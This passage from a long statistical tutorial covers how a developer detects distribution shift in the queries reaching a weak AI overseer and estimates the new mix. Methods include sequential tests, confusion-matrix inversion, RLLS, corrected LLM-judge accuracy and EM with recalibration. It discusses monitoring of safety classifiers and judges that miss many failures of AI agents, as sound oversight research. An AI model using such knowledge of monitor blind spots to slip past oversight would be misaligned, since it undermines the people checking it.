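A developer will want to repeat the test as queries arrive, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. With independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Tests that share a calibration set aren't independent, but the risk still accumulates. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard statistical bound with a 10% error rate. The rate held for a single check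 but was soon exceeded when they checked repeatedly. Dividing the 10% among the checks keeps the overall error rate within the limit, but it reduces the power to detect a real change because the correction doesn't account for the data that successive checks share.

One practical approach compares the calibration set with a sliding window of recent cases and sets the alarm threshold by simulation. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this for four classifiers that score text for harmfulness. The monitor detected 86.8% of shifts while raising no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 items on average. False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. But a simulated threshold is only valid for streams of the length and kind simulated.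 On more varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative traffic.

Sequential tests limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Many of them work like a series of bets. Suppose the developer knows that the old tag rate is exactly 24% and suspects that it is now 45%. The developer starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.45/0.24 whenever the tagger says "B", and multiplies it by 0.55/0.76 otherwise. If the rate is still 24%, the bet is fair, since the average multiplier is

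0.24 × (0.45/0.24) + 0.76 × (0.55/0.76) = 1.

By Ville's inequality, a stake in fair bets that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Raising the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. If the rate being tested is really 45%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 30 queries on average.

In practice the 24% is an estimate, and an unlucky calibration sample would distort every bet. Adding new queries to the calibration set would reduce this problem, but after a shift it would also make the new mix look normal. Kuang and Xia keep the calibration set fixed and correct the odds. They rank each new score, such as the tagger's probability of "B", among the *n* calibration scores, which leaves *n* + 1 possible positions. If nothing has changed, the *t*-th query lands in position *j* with probability

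(1 + *N*ⱼ) / (*n* + *t*),

where *N*ⱼ is the number of earlier queries that landed there. A position that has already caught many queries is probably a wide gap between calibration scores, so it is likely to catch more. Bets at these odds are fair whatever the distribution of the scores.

The developer still has to decide which kind of change to bet on. One of Kuang and Xia's versions looks for scores that are generally higher or lower than before, which would suit growth in type B. With 50 clean photographs for calibration, it detected the change 80% of the time after 20 heavily corrupted ones. When the scores spread out evenly in both directions, it almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while a version designed for changes in spread almost always did. Averaging the two versions' stakes worked in both situations, with a small delay.

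### What an alarm means

A true alarm means that the inputs have changed in some way. This holds for any kind of shift, because the distribution of a fixed classifier's outputs can't change unless the distribution of its inputs does. But the alarm doesn't show what changed. A rise in the tag rate could come from more security-sensitive edits or from routine edits that have started to look different, and a change within a type can also hide a change in the mix. In Leong's experiment, the shifted texts were worded differently from the reference texts and were mostly harmful, while the reference texts were benign, so either difference could have set off the monitor.

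Roschewitz and colleagues add a second step to narrow down the cause. They estimate the new disease frequency, resample the reference images to match it and repeat the feature test. If the difference disappears, they attribute the alarm to a change in disease frequency alone. With 1,000 images, this method correctly identified 95% of changes in frequency alone and 85% of changes in both frequency and image characteristics.

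An alarm also doesn't mean that the overseer has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues' detectors raised an alarm when comparing MNIST's own training and test sets, apparently because the sixes slant differently, but the difference did no harm. In the running example, if the share of type B fell to 10%, the test would raise an alarm even though the overseer's accuracy would rise to 92.5%.

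Podkopaev and Ramdas propose raising an alarm only when a model's error rate has grown by more than a set tolerance. Their method needs the right answers for at least some of the new cases, which can be hard or impossible to get for a weak overseer. Without them, the developer has to infer the increase in errors from the size of the change in the mix.

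## Estimating the new mix by inverting a confusion matrix

The developer in the running example can work out the size of the change from three tag rates. The tagger says "B" on 10% of routine edits, 80% of security-sensitive changes and 45% of the new queries. Solving the mixing identity for *b*, the share of type B among the queries, gives

*b* = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50.

So half of the queries are security-sensitive, compared with a fifth of the calibration set. Each type's importance weight is its new share divided by its old share, which gives 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 for type A and 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 for type B.

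With these weights the developer can recompute the overseer's error rate from the old labels. In the calibration set, 4% of cases are routine edits that the overseer got wrong and 6% are security-sensitive changes that it got wrong. Among the queries, the error rate should be

0.625 × 0.04 + 2.5 × 0.06 = 0.175.

This is the correct figure for a half-and-half mix, and nobody has had to label a query to get it.

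### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of types and call it black-box shift estimation, or BBSE. It starts from a confusion matrix *C* that records the share of calibration cases with each combination of tag and type. For example, 80% of the cases are routine edits and the tagger assigns "A" to 90% of those, so the entry for that combination is 0.72.

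| | Type A | Type B | Tag rate among the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger says "A" | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Tagger says "B" | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

If a type becomes 2.5 times as common and its cases look the same as before, both numbers in its column grow by a factor of 2.5. The tag rates among the queries are therefore

0.72*w*_A + 0.04*w*_B = 0.55

0.08*w*_A + 0.16*w*_B = 0.45,

and the solution is again 0.625 and 2.5. In matrix form the equations are *Cw* = *μ*, where *w* lists the weights and *μ* the tag rates among the queries. BBSE measures *C* and *μ* from samples and computes *w* = *C*⁻¹*μ*. Multiplying each weight by the type's old share gives the new mix.

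The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The cases within each type keep the same distribution (label shift).
2. Every type that occurs among the queries also occurs in the calibration set.
3. The matrix *C* has an inverse, which means that no type's column is a weighted sum of the others.

Under these assumptions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true weights as both samples grow. The tagger can be biased, or even wrong most of the time, because the matrix records how often it makes errors. Its probabilities need not be calibrated.

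The developer can check the third assumption on the calibration set. But the equations, like the shift test, don't distinguish a change in the mix from a change within a type, so the developer can't use them to detect a failure of the first assumption.

### How precise the estimate is

With 1,000 queries, the standard error of the 45% tag rate is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000), or about 0.016. Dividing by 0.70, the difference between the tagger's two rates, gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the share of type B. The 95% interval for the share is 46% to 54%, so the overseer's accuracy is probably between 81% and 84%.

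A worse tagger makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose it labels 55% of type B queries and 45% of type A queries as "B". The developer then divides by 0.10, and the standard error rises to about 0.16. The interval runs from 19% to 81%, so the developer can't rule out from 1,000 queries that the share is still 20%. Matching the better tagger's precision would take about 50,000 queries.

These figures are correct only if the tagger's error rates are known exactly. In a calibration set of 1,000 cases, only 200 are type B, and estimating the 80% rate from those 200 adds almost as much variance as sampling the queries does. With the uncertainty in the error rates included, the better tagger's standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.031. Labelling 500 cases of each type instead would reduce it to 0.028. This works with BBSE because the method uses only the tag rates within each type, and Lipton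 and colleagues recommend a balanced calibration set to anyone who can choose its composition.

When there are more than two types, no single difference determines the precision. Lipton and colleagues use σ_min, the smallest singular value of *C*. Multiplying a change in the weights by *C* gives the resulting change in tag rates, and σ_min is the smallest possible ratio of the size of the tag-rate change to the size of the weight change. If σ_min is close to zero, some large change in the mix barely affects the tag rates, and inverting the matrix turns a little noise in those rates into a large error. For a perfect tagger, σ_min equals the share of the rarest type, which is 0.20 here. It is 0.15 for the tagger in the example, 0.03 for the worse one, and zero for any tagger that treats two types identically.

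For *n* calibration cases, *m* queries and *k* types, the error bound is

‖estimated *w* − true *w*‖² ≤ (constant / σ_min²) × [ ‖*w*‖² log *n* / *n* + *k* log *m* / *m* ].

The bound holds with high probability once *n* exceeds 80 log *n* / σ_min². The first term in the brackets comes from noise in the confusion matrix and grows with the size of the shift. The second comes from noise in the queries' tag rates. The bound is useful for seeing how the error scales, but its constants are too conservative for choosing a sample size. For the tagger in the example, it applies only above about 35,000 calibration cases, although the estimate is already useful with 1,000.

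Because σ_min depends only on labelled calibration data, a developer can compute it before any queries arrive. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the tagger with the largest σ_min. Their algorithm leaves all weights at 1 if σ_min is below a set threshold.

### Impossible answers and inseparable types

If the tagger labels fewer than 10% of the queries "B", the formula gives a negative share of type B. Chance alone can cause this when type B is rare. If 2% of 200 queries are type B, the tagger will label 11.4% of the 200 "B" on average, but it will label fewer than 10% "B" about one time in four.

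The usual fix is clipping, which replaces negative values with zero. Lipton and colleagues clip the weights before they retrain a model, because a negative weight would reward the model for its mistakes on that type. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also clips when it estimates how often different reviewers make similar points. Its classifier wrongly marks 3.2% of dissimilar pairs as similar, so when it marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the study estimates that the true share is zero.

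Clipping can also hide a real problem. A tag rate of 5% among 1,000 queries would be five standard errors below the lowest rate that any mix of the two types could produce. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) points out that an impossible estimate can be a sign that the measured error rates don't apply to the new data. In this example, routine edits have probably changed.

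With several types, clipped shares may no longer add up to 1. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, instead choose the valid mix whose predicted tag rates are closest to the observed rates.

If type B is so rare in the tagger's training data that the tagger never assigns the tag "B", its tags contain no information about the mix, but its probabilities might. Suppose its probability for type B averages 0.10 on routine edits and 0.40 on security-sensitive changes, but never reaches one half, so every case is tagged "A". If the average among the queries is 0.25, the same formula gives a type B share of (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.40 − 0.10) = 50%. This also works with more types, using average probabilities in place of tag rates. Damke and Hüllermeier caution that whether these soft outputs beat hard tags depends on the problem and on how good the probabilities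 are.

If even the soft outputs can't separate two types, the developer can merge them and estimate their combined share. This is safe when the tagger treats both types alike. Otherwise, merging can violate the label shift assumption. For example, if type B consists of two equally common kinds of change, which the tagger marks "B" 80% and 60% of the time, the merged rate is 70%. If the queries are then half routine edits and half changes of the first kind, the tagger marks 45% of them "B", and the formula estimates B's share as 0.35/0.60, or 58%, instead of the true 50%.

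The pseudo-inverse, which Lipton and colleagues also mention, needs no merging. When many sets of weights fit the tag rates equally well, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the earlier example where encryption changes replaced login changes, the true weights are 2 for encryption and 0 for login. The pseudo-inverse would return 1 for both, wrongly indicating that the mix had not changed.

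### Regularizing the weights

Small samples can make plain inversion fail badly, because a matrix measured from few cases may come close to having no inverse even if the true matrix is well behaved. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, developed a variant called RLLS for this situation. It estimates how far each weight departs from 1. If *d* lists these departures, RLLS first chooses the *d* that minimizes

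‖*Cd* − (change in tag rates)‖ + Δ‖*d*‖,

where Δ reflects the likely error in the measured matrix and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The second term penalizes large departures, so the method reports a big shift only if the tag rates support it. It then sets the weights to 1 + λ*d*, with λ between 0 and 1.

The penalty would make no difference for the tagger in the example. The minimum is exactly the BBSE solution as long as the measured matrix has an inverse and Δ is smaller than σ_min. Measuring the matrix on 1,000 cases typically gives an error of about 0.02, well below this tagger's σ_min of 0.15. For the worse tagger, whose σ_min is 0.03, a cautious choice of Δ could shrink the estimate considerably.

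Setting λ below 1 moves the estimated mix back toward the old one. In the example, *d* is −0.375 for type A and 1.5 for type B. With λ = 0.5, the weights become 0.81 and 1.75, which gives type B a 35% share, halfway between the old 20% and the estimated 50%.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' rule of thumb is to apply the full correction if *m* is at least 1 / [*d*_max² (σ_min − 1/√*n*)²] and no correction otherwise. Here *d*_max is the largest shift the developer expects. With 10,000 calibration cases and a *d*_max equal to the actual shift, the threshold is about 20 queries for the better tagger and 1,400 for the worse one. The rule leaves out logarithmic factors, so the difference between the taggers is more reliable than the exact thresholds.

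Their experiments on handwritten digits show a similar pattern. The calibration set had 1,000 images, with five of the ten digits rare, while all digits were equally common in the target data. With fewer than about ten target images, a classifier trained without weights was the most accurate. Partial correction worked best with between 10 and 500 target images, and full correction with more than 1,000. With a better initial classifier, full correction became worthwhile with fewer target images.

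RLLS estimated the weights more accurately than BBSE did, especially for large shifts and small samples. Its error bound is also smaller by a factor of about *k* and doesn't require a minimum number of calibration cases. But in some experiments, training without weights beat both methods. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion about real data, which seldom satisfy label shift exactly.

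### Older versions of the same formula

Epidemiologists have long used the two-class version to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Damke and Hüllermeier trace it back at least to Gart and Buck (1966). It is usually named after Rogan and Gladen, whose 1978 paper *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of prevalence and gave the correction.

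Edwards and colleagues apply this correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. When a condition is rare, most positive results could be false, so the correction depends heavily on the false positive rate.

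Machine-learning researchers arrived at the formula through quantification, the task of estimating how many cases belong to each class without needing to classify each one correctly. According to *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016), the name "quantification" comes from papers by George Forman, who had to track the changing frequency of support issues at HP. Counting a classifier's outputs is called "classify and count", and the corrected version is called "adjusted count". *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses adjusted count to correct for its LLM judge's mistakes.

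Lipton and colleagues learned of these precedents only after submitting their paper. Their own contributions were the error bound, the shift test and the use of the weights to retrain modern classifiers.

### Correcting the verdicts of an LLM judge

The same formula works when the label is the correct verdict and the overseer takes the place of the tagger. Lee and colleagues recommend this for LLM judges. Let α be the share of answers that the judge accepts, *r*₁ the share of good answers it accepts and *r*₀ the share of bad answers it rejects. The estimated share of good answers is

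θ = (α + *r*₀ − 1) / (*r*₀ + *r*₁ − 1).

For example, if a judge accepts 90% of good answers, rejects 70% of bad ones and accepts 60% of all answers, then θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 50%. The denominator is Youden's index. The estimate becomes unstable when this index is close to zero, as it does for a tagger with similar rates on both types.

This is a serious limitation for weak overseers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that carry out transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true share of failures could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. In one setting the judge flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct.

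For the confidence interval, Lee and colleagues use the variance

[ α(1 − α)/*m* + (1 − θ)² *r*₀(1 − *r*₀)/*n*₀ + θ² *r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ ] / (*r*₀ + *r*₁ − 1)²,

where *m* is the number of test answers and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. The three terms reflect uncertainty about the acceptance rate, about *r*₀ and about *r*₁. The 95% interval is roughly θ ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance. To make it more reliable in small samples, they pretend to have seen a few extra successes and failures when they estimate each rate, and shift the center slightly.

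They simulated the judge above with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. An interval built around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the judge's two kinds of error roughly cancel out.

Judging a large test set is cheap, so calibration labels are usually the bottleneck. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing them so that

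*n*₀ / *n*₁ ≈ (1/α − 1) × √[(1 − *r*₀)/(1 − *r*₁)].

A small pilot sample, such as ten answers of each kind, provides first estimates of the rates. With 200 labels, a judge like the one above and an acceptance rate of 50%, the rule assigns 127 labels to bad answers and 73 to good ones. With unlimited test answers, this makes the interval about 8% shorter than an even split would. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, so it isn't quite optimal here. Minimizing the variance directly would assign 151 labels to bad answers and shorten the interval by 11%.

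### Five estimators when accuracy shifts

Lee and colleagues compare the correction with four alternatives in a simulation. The judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones in both the calibration and test sets. Good answers always make up 50% of the test set, but their share of the calibration set varies from 25% to 75%. The last two columns of the table give each method's expected result when that share is 25% and 75%, calculated from these rates.

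| Estimator | Calculation | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate when calibration accuracy is 25% | Estimate when it is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | judge's acceptance rate on the test set | nothing, but the judge must accept as many answers as are good | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration only | share of good answers in the calibration set | share of good answers | 25% | 75% |
| Prediction-powered inference | acceptance rate on the test set, minus the judge's average overstatement on the calibration set | average overstatement | 40% | 60% |
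| Conditional calibration | chance that an accepted or rejected answer is good, applied to the test verdicts | those chances | 32% | 66% |
| Misclassification-adjusted (Lee and colleagues) | the formula for θ | error rates on good and on bad answers | 50% | 50% |

Prediction-powered inference fails here because the judge's average overstatement depends on how many answers are good. When 25% of the calibration answers are good, the judge accepts 45% of them, an overstatement of 20 points. On the test set, where 50% are good, it accepts 60%, an overstatement of 10 points, so subtracting 20 points gives an estimate of 40% instead of 50%. When 75% of the calibration answers are good, the judge's two kinds of error cancel, so the method leaves the estimate at 60%. The misclassification-adjusted estimator avoids this problem by measuring the error rates on good and bad answers separately.

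The result depends on the simulation holding the judge's error rates fixed. If it had instead held fixed the chance that an accepted answer is good, conditional calibration would have been unbiased and the adjusted estimator biased. The adjusted estimator also fails if the judge's error rates differ between models, as Fiedler found. Prediction-powered inference has no such bias when the calibration answers are a random sample of the test answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it can also have a lower variance in that case.

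### When human labels alone are more precise

Removing bias usually adds noise. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used an automatic scorer to compare two conditions in an interactive evaluation of language models. The correction reduced the measured difference from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, so the data no longer showed which condition had the higher rate.

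Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off when they ranked six chatbots by how often users preferred them on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. They used 10% of the votes for calibration and repeated the analysis over 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never gave the correct order, while the corrected ones did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the correction reduced the share of splits with the correct order from 86% to 46%. It helped GPT-4.1 only when they used 40% of the votes for calibration, raising that share from 61% to 75%.

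People could also skip the judge and label a random sample of the test answers themselves. To compare the two approaches, Lee and colleagues give both the same number of human labels and let the judge evaluate unlimited test answers. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right more than 85.4% of the time for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than human labels alone. Even then, the corrected estimate has a lower variance only when the share of good answers isn't too close to 0 or 1. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, that share must be between 17% and 83%.

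On Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, none of the seven judges tested met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Better judges may not help much, because each reference label is a single user's vote, and disagreement among users probably limits how well any judge can predict it. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini met the condition when estimating how often people preferred GPT-4's answers.

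A change in the mix can move an overseer's accuracy across this threshold. The overseer in the running example is right 90% of the time on the calibration mix, which is enough if it errs equally often on good and bad edits. On the half-and-half mix its accuracy is 82.5%, and human labels alone would be more precise at any true share of acceptable edits. However, this comparison assumes that both approaches need new labels. A developer who already has a calibration set can reuse it for every new batch of queries as long as the error rates hold, while human labels on one batch measure only that batch's accuracy.

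## Estimating the new mix by expectation–maximisation

Matrix inversion uses only the tagger's hard labels, so an edit that the tagger rates 99% likely to be security-sensitive counts the same as one it rates 51% likely. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to estimate the new mix from the tagger's probabilities instead.

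Those probabilities are only right for the old mix. In the calibration set, two thirds of the edits tagged "B" are type B (0.16 out of 0.24). If half of the queries are type B, the figure rises to 89% (0.40 out of 0.45), although the tagger hasn't changed. A developer could correct the probabilities if they knew the new mix, and could find the new mix by averaging the corrected probabilities. Saerens and colleagues start from the old mix and alternate between these two calculations until the numbers settle. This is an example of expectation–maximisation, or EM, a general method for fitting a model when some of the data (here, the queries' types) are missing.

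### The procedure

Let *p*(*t*) be the old share of type *t*, *p*(*t*|*x*) the tagger's probability that case *x* is of type *t*, and *q*ₛ(*t*) the estimated new share after *s* rounds. Each round has two steps:

1. Multiply each probability by the ratio of the estimated new share to the old share, then divide by the total so that the probabilities for each case add up to 1:

*q*ₛ(*t*|*x*) = [*q*ₛ(*t*)/*p*(*t*)] *p*(*t*|*x*) / Σᵤ [*q*ₛ(*u*)/*p*(*u*)] *p*(*u*|*x*)

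2. Average the results over the *m* queries to get the next estimate:

*q*ₛ₊₁(*t*) = (1/*m*) Σₓ *q*ₛ(*t*|*x*)

The first step is Bayes' rule. The probability that a case belongs to a given type is proportional to the type's share times the chance that the type produces such a case. Under label shift only the shares change, so the new probability is proportional to the old one times the ratio of the type's new share to its old share.

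In the running example, suppose the developer has only the hard tags. Each tag still implies a probability that the edit is type B. On the calibration mix, that probability is 67% for an edit tagged "B" and 5.3% (0.04 out of 0.76) for an edit tagged "A". Of the queries, 45% are tagged "B".

| Assumed share of B | Chance of B if tagged "B" | Chance of B if tagged "A" | Average over the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
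| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Each average becomes the assumed share in the next row. The estimate settles at 0.50, which is also the answer from matrix inversion.

Each round here removes about half of the remaining error. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds in their main simulation. A poor tagger makes the procedure much slower. With the worse tagger from the previous section, which marks 55% of type B and 45% of type A as "B", the estimate would take more than 300 rounds to get from 20% to 49%. A cap of 100 rounds, which Iqbal and colleagues use on their own data, would stop it at about 37%. A developer should therefore check that the estimate has stopped changing before interpreting it.

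### Why there is only one peak

Every round increases the likelihood of the queries, meaning the probability that a given mix would produce the cases observed. Its logarithm is

log-likelihood = Σₓ log [ Σₜ *q*(*t*) *p*(*t*|*x*)/*p*(*t*) ] + a constant.

The ratio *p*(*t*|*x*)/*p*(*t*) can replace the probability that type *t* produces case *x*, because the two differ only by a factor that is the same for every type and can be included in the constant. This makes the method practical for code or text, since nobody has to model what a security-sensitive edit looks like.

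*EM with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that EM can't get stuck on a lower local peak, which Saerens and colleagues had warned might happen. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms, each taken of a weighted sum of the shares, with weights that don't depend on the mix. Each logarithm is concave in the shares (it curves downward everywhere), so their sum is also concave and has no lower peaks. The developer only has to start with every share above zero, because EM updates shares by multiplying them, and a share that starts at zero stays at zero.

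For the hard tags in the example, the log-likelihood per query is, up to a constant,

0.45 log(0.10 + 0.70*b*) + 0.55 log(0.90 − 0.70*b*).

The likelihood is highest when the predicted tag rate, 0.10 + 0.70*b*, equals the observed 0.45, which is the equation matrix inversion solves. With more types, expectation–maximisation and matrix inversion also agree on hard tags, provided that inversion returns a valid mix. *Plant recognition by AI* applies the hard-tag version to a classifier's decisions, using its confusion matrix. It also suggests estimating separate class shares for different locations, and a software company could likewise estimate a separate mix for each code repository.

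When inversion returns an impossible mix, EM instead moves toward a share of zero and stops there, so its answer is always a valid mix. Like clipping, this can hide a change in the tagger's error rates, but the developer can check for one by comparing the observed tag rate with the rate the fitted mix predicts.

A concave function can have a flat top, and the log-likelihood has one when the tagger treats login and encryption changes identically. EM then keeps the old ratio between the two, so, like inversion, it misses a shift from one to the other.

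Saerens and colleagues also use the likelihood to test whether the mix has changed. Their statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood at the estimated mix and at the old mix, which they compare with a chi-squared distribution that has one fewer degree of freedom than there are types. For 100 queries with a 45% tag rate, the statistic is 21, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. In their simulation, with 1,000 cases in each test set, the test detected all 80 shifts of ten percentage points or more at the 1% level and raised no false alarms in ten unshifted sets. But the test assumes the tagger's probabilities are exact, so errors in them can look like a shift.

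### What finer probabilities add

Suppose the tagger reports four grades of confidence. The totals are the same as before, so 10% of type A and 80% of type B fall in the two "B" grades.

| Grade | Share of type A | Share of type B | Chance of B on the calibration mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly A | 70% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Probably A | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Probably B | 9% | 40% | 53% |
| Clearly B | 1% | 40% | 91% |

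For 1,000 queries, half of them type B, using the grades reduces the standard error of the estimated share of B from 2.2 to 2.0 percentage points, if the rates in the table are known exactly. Collecting 22% more queries would give the same improvement. The grades help far more when type B is rare. If only 1% of the queries are type B, 93% of the hard "B" tags are false alarms, and random variation in the number of false alarms obscures the number of correct tags. Routine edits rarely get the grade "clearly B", so that grade is much more informative, and using all four grades improves the estimate as much as having about 2.5 times as many queries.

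Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, confirmed that EM's advantage over matrix inversion comes from using finer probabilities, not from maximizing a likelihood. When they gave EM only the probabilities implied by hard tags, its error was about the same as that of matrix inversion on simulated data, handwritten digits and small photographs. In a further simulation, they sorted the true probabilities into bins, replaced each one with its bin's average, and found that the error fell as they used more bins. They point out that more bins could make the estimate worse in practice, because a fixed number of labelled cases would leave fewer for estimating each bin's average.

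### When the probabilities are biased

Unlike matrix inversion, EM takes the tagger's probabilities at face value, so it can go badly wrong if they are not calibrated.

A tagger might make the same hard decisions as before but overstate the odds of type B by a factor of two, reporting 80% where the true chance on the calibration mix is 67%, and 10% where it is 5.3%. This could easily happen if the developer trained it on a set in which a third of the cases were type B, to give it enough examples of the rare type. With the old share set to 20%, EM would then estimate that type B makes up 38% of the *calibration* cases and 77% of the half-and-half queries.

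Part of the trouble is the choice of old shares, the *p*(*t*) in the formulas. Saerens and colleagues count labels, which gives 20%. Alexandari and colleagues use the tagger's average probability over held-out calibration cases, which here is

0.24 × 0.80 + 0.76 × 0.10 = 26.8%.

They prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns the old shares if and only if those shares equal the average prediction. With 26.8% as the old share, EM leaves the calibration mix unchanged. On the half-and-half queries it estimates 59%, which is still wrong but much closer to the true 50% than before. That estimate implies an importance weight of 2.2 for type B instead of the correct 2.5.

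The choice of old shares had a large effect in an experiment on photographs of diabetic eye disease. Alexandari and colleagues changed the proportion of healthy eyes and used EM to adjust a classifier whose probabilities still had a systematic bias after temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method. Using average predictions as the old shares raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the shift and the number of labelled images, while using label counts lowered it by 56 to 83 points.

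A better remedy is to remove the bias. Temperature scaling divides every log-probability by one number *T*, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. A temperature of 2 would correct the biased tagger's 80% to 67%, but it would also raise the 10% to 25%, when that figure should fall to 5.3%. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant for each type:

new *p*(*t*|*x*) ∝ exp[ log *p*(*t*|*x*) / *T* + *c*ₜ ].

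The developer chooses the values of *T* and the constants that make the labels of held-out calibration cases most likely. For the biased tagger, this gives *T* = 1 and halves the odds of type B, which corrects both probabilities exactly.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 2,000 labelled images and the strongest shift, EM's mean squared error in the weights was 0.028 without recalibration and 0.031 after temperature scaling. Bias correction reduced it to 0.0014. In the eye-disease experiment, accuracy then rose by about 3.5 to 4.6 points, whichever old shares Alexandari and colleagues used.

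Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can miss this kind of bias. It groups predictions by the confidence of the top answer and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was almost the same after temperature scaling (1.07%) as after bias correction (1.06%). The log-probability of the correct labels did distinguish the two methods, because it depends on the probability given to the correct class, whether or not that class is the top answer. A developer can also run EM on calibration cases held out from the recalibration, to see whether it returns roughly the old mix.

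### When more queries don't help

Garg and colleagues prove that, under label shift, EM converges to the true weights if two conditions hold:

1. The tagger's probabilities are calibrated as a set. Among calibration cases that receive the same list of probabilities, each type occurs as often as the list states.
2. The matrix of the tagger's average probabilities for each true type has an inverse.

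Matrix inversion requires the second condition when it uses average probabilities. A tagger that gave every edit a 20% chance of being type B would meet the first condition but fail the second.

With two types, the first condition only requires the probability of B to be right. With three or more, the probabilities must be right as a set, and checking each type separately isn't enough. Garg and colleagues construct a three-type tagger that passes the separate checks because its errors cancel out across cases. For example, where it reports 10%, 20% and 70%, the true proportions are 20%, 10% and 70%. On a target mix of 80%, 10% and 10%, EM would estimate roughly 84%, 8% and 8%, even with unlimited queries. Bias-corrected temperature scaling, which fits one temperature and a constant per type, doesn't guarantee full calibration, although it worked well in the experiments.

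They also split the error into two parts. In simplified form, the bound is

‖estimated *w* − true *w*‖ ≤ (1/σ) × [ constant/√*m* + constant × calibration error ],

where σ measures how sharply the likelihood curves in its flattest direction. The first term is sampling noise, and it shrinks as queries arrive. The second comes from miscalibration, and no number of queries will reduce it. The biased tagger above, used with label counts, would settle on 77% after a million queries as surely as after a thousand. Reducing this term takes labelled calibration cases. If the developer recalibrates on *n* of them, the calibration error is at most the smallest error that the recalibration formula can achieve plus a term that shrinks like 1/√*n*.

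In one simple case, Garg and colleagues calculate exactly how much error miscalibration causes in the estimate, and find it proportional to both the calibration error and the size of the shift. For example, a classifier of two equally common classes might be right 84% of the time but always report 95% confidence. If one class grows to 80% of the cases, EM will estimate its share at 73%. If the mix stays at half and half, the estimate will be correct, so checking the estimate on unshifted cases would not reveal the overconfidence.

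Probabilities that are only roughly right can have a modest effect on EM's estimate. When Saerens and colleagues cut a neural network's training set from 1,000 cases to 100, the average gap between its probabilities and the true ones grew from about 0.11 to 0.20, and EM's average estimate of a true 20% share moved from about 22% to 24%. Cutting the number of test cases from 1,000 to 100 barely changed the estimates, but each was averaged over ten runs, which cancels much of the sampling noise. A developer with a single batch of 100 queries would get a noisier estimate.

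### Updating the mix one case at a time

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method that depends less on the exact probabilities. Their method, LEIP, works as follows:

1. Select the queries on which the tagger is most confident, assume that their top labels are right, and count the labels to get a first estimate of the mix.
2. Take the remaining queries in order, from the most confident to the least. Rescale each one's probabilities with the current estimate, as in EM, then add its top label to the count and update the estimate.
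3. Rescale all the queries with the final estimate and count the top labels once more.

The first step selects a proportion of the queries equal to the tagger's lowest accuracy on any one type. In the running example, the tagger is right on 90% of type A and 80% of type B, so the method would start with the 80% of queries tagged with the highest confidence.

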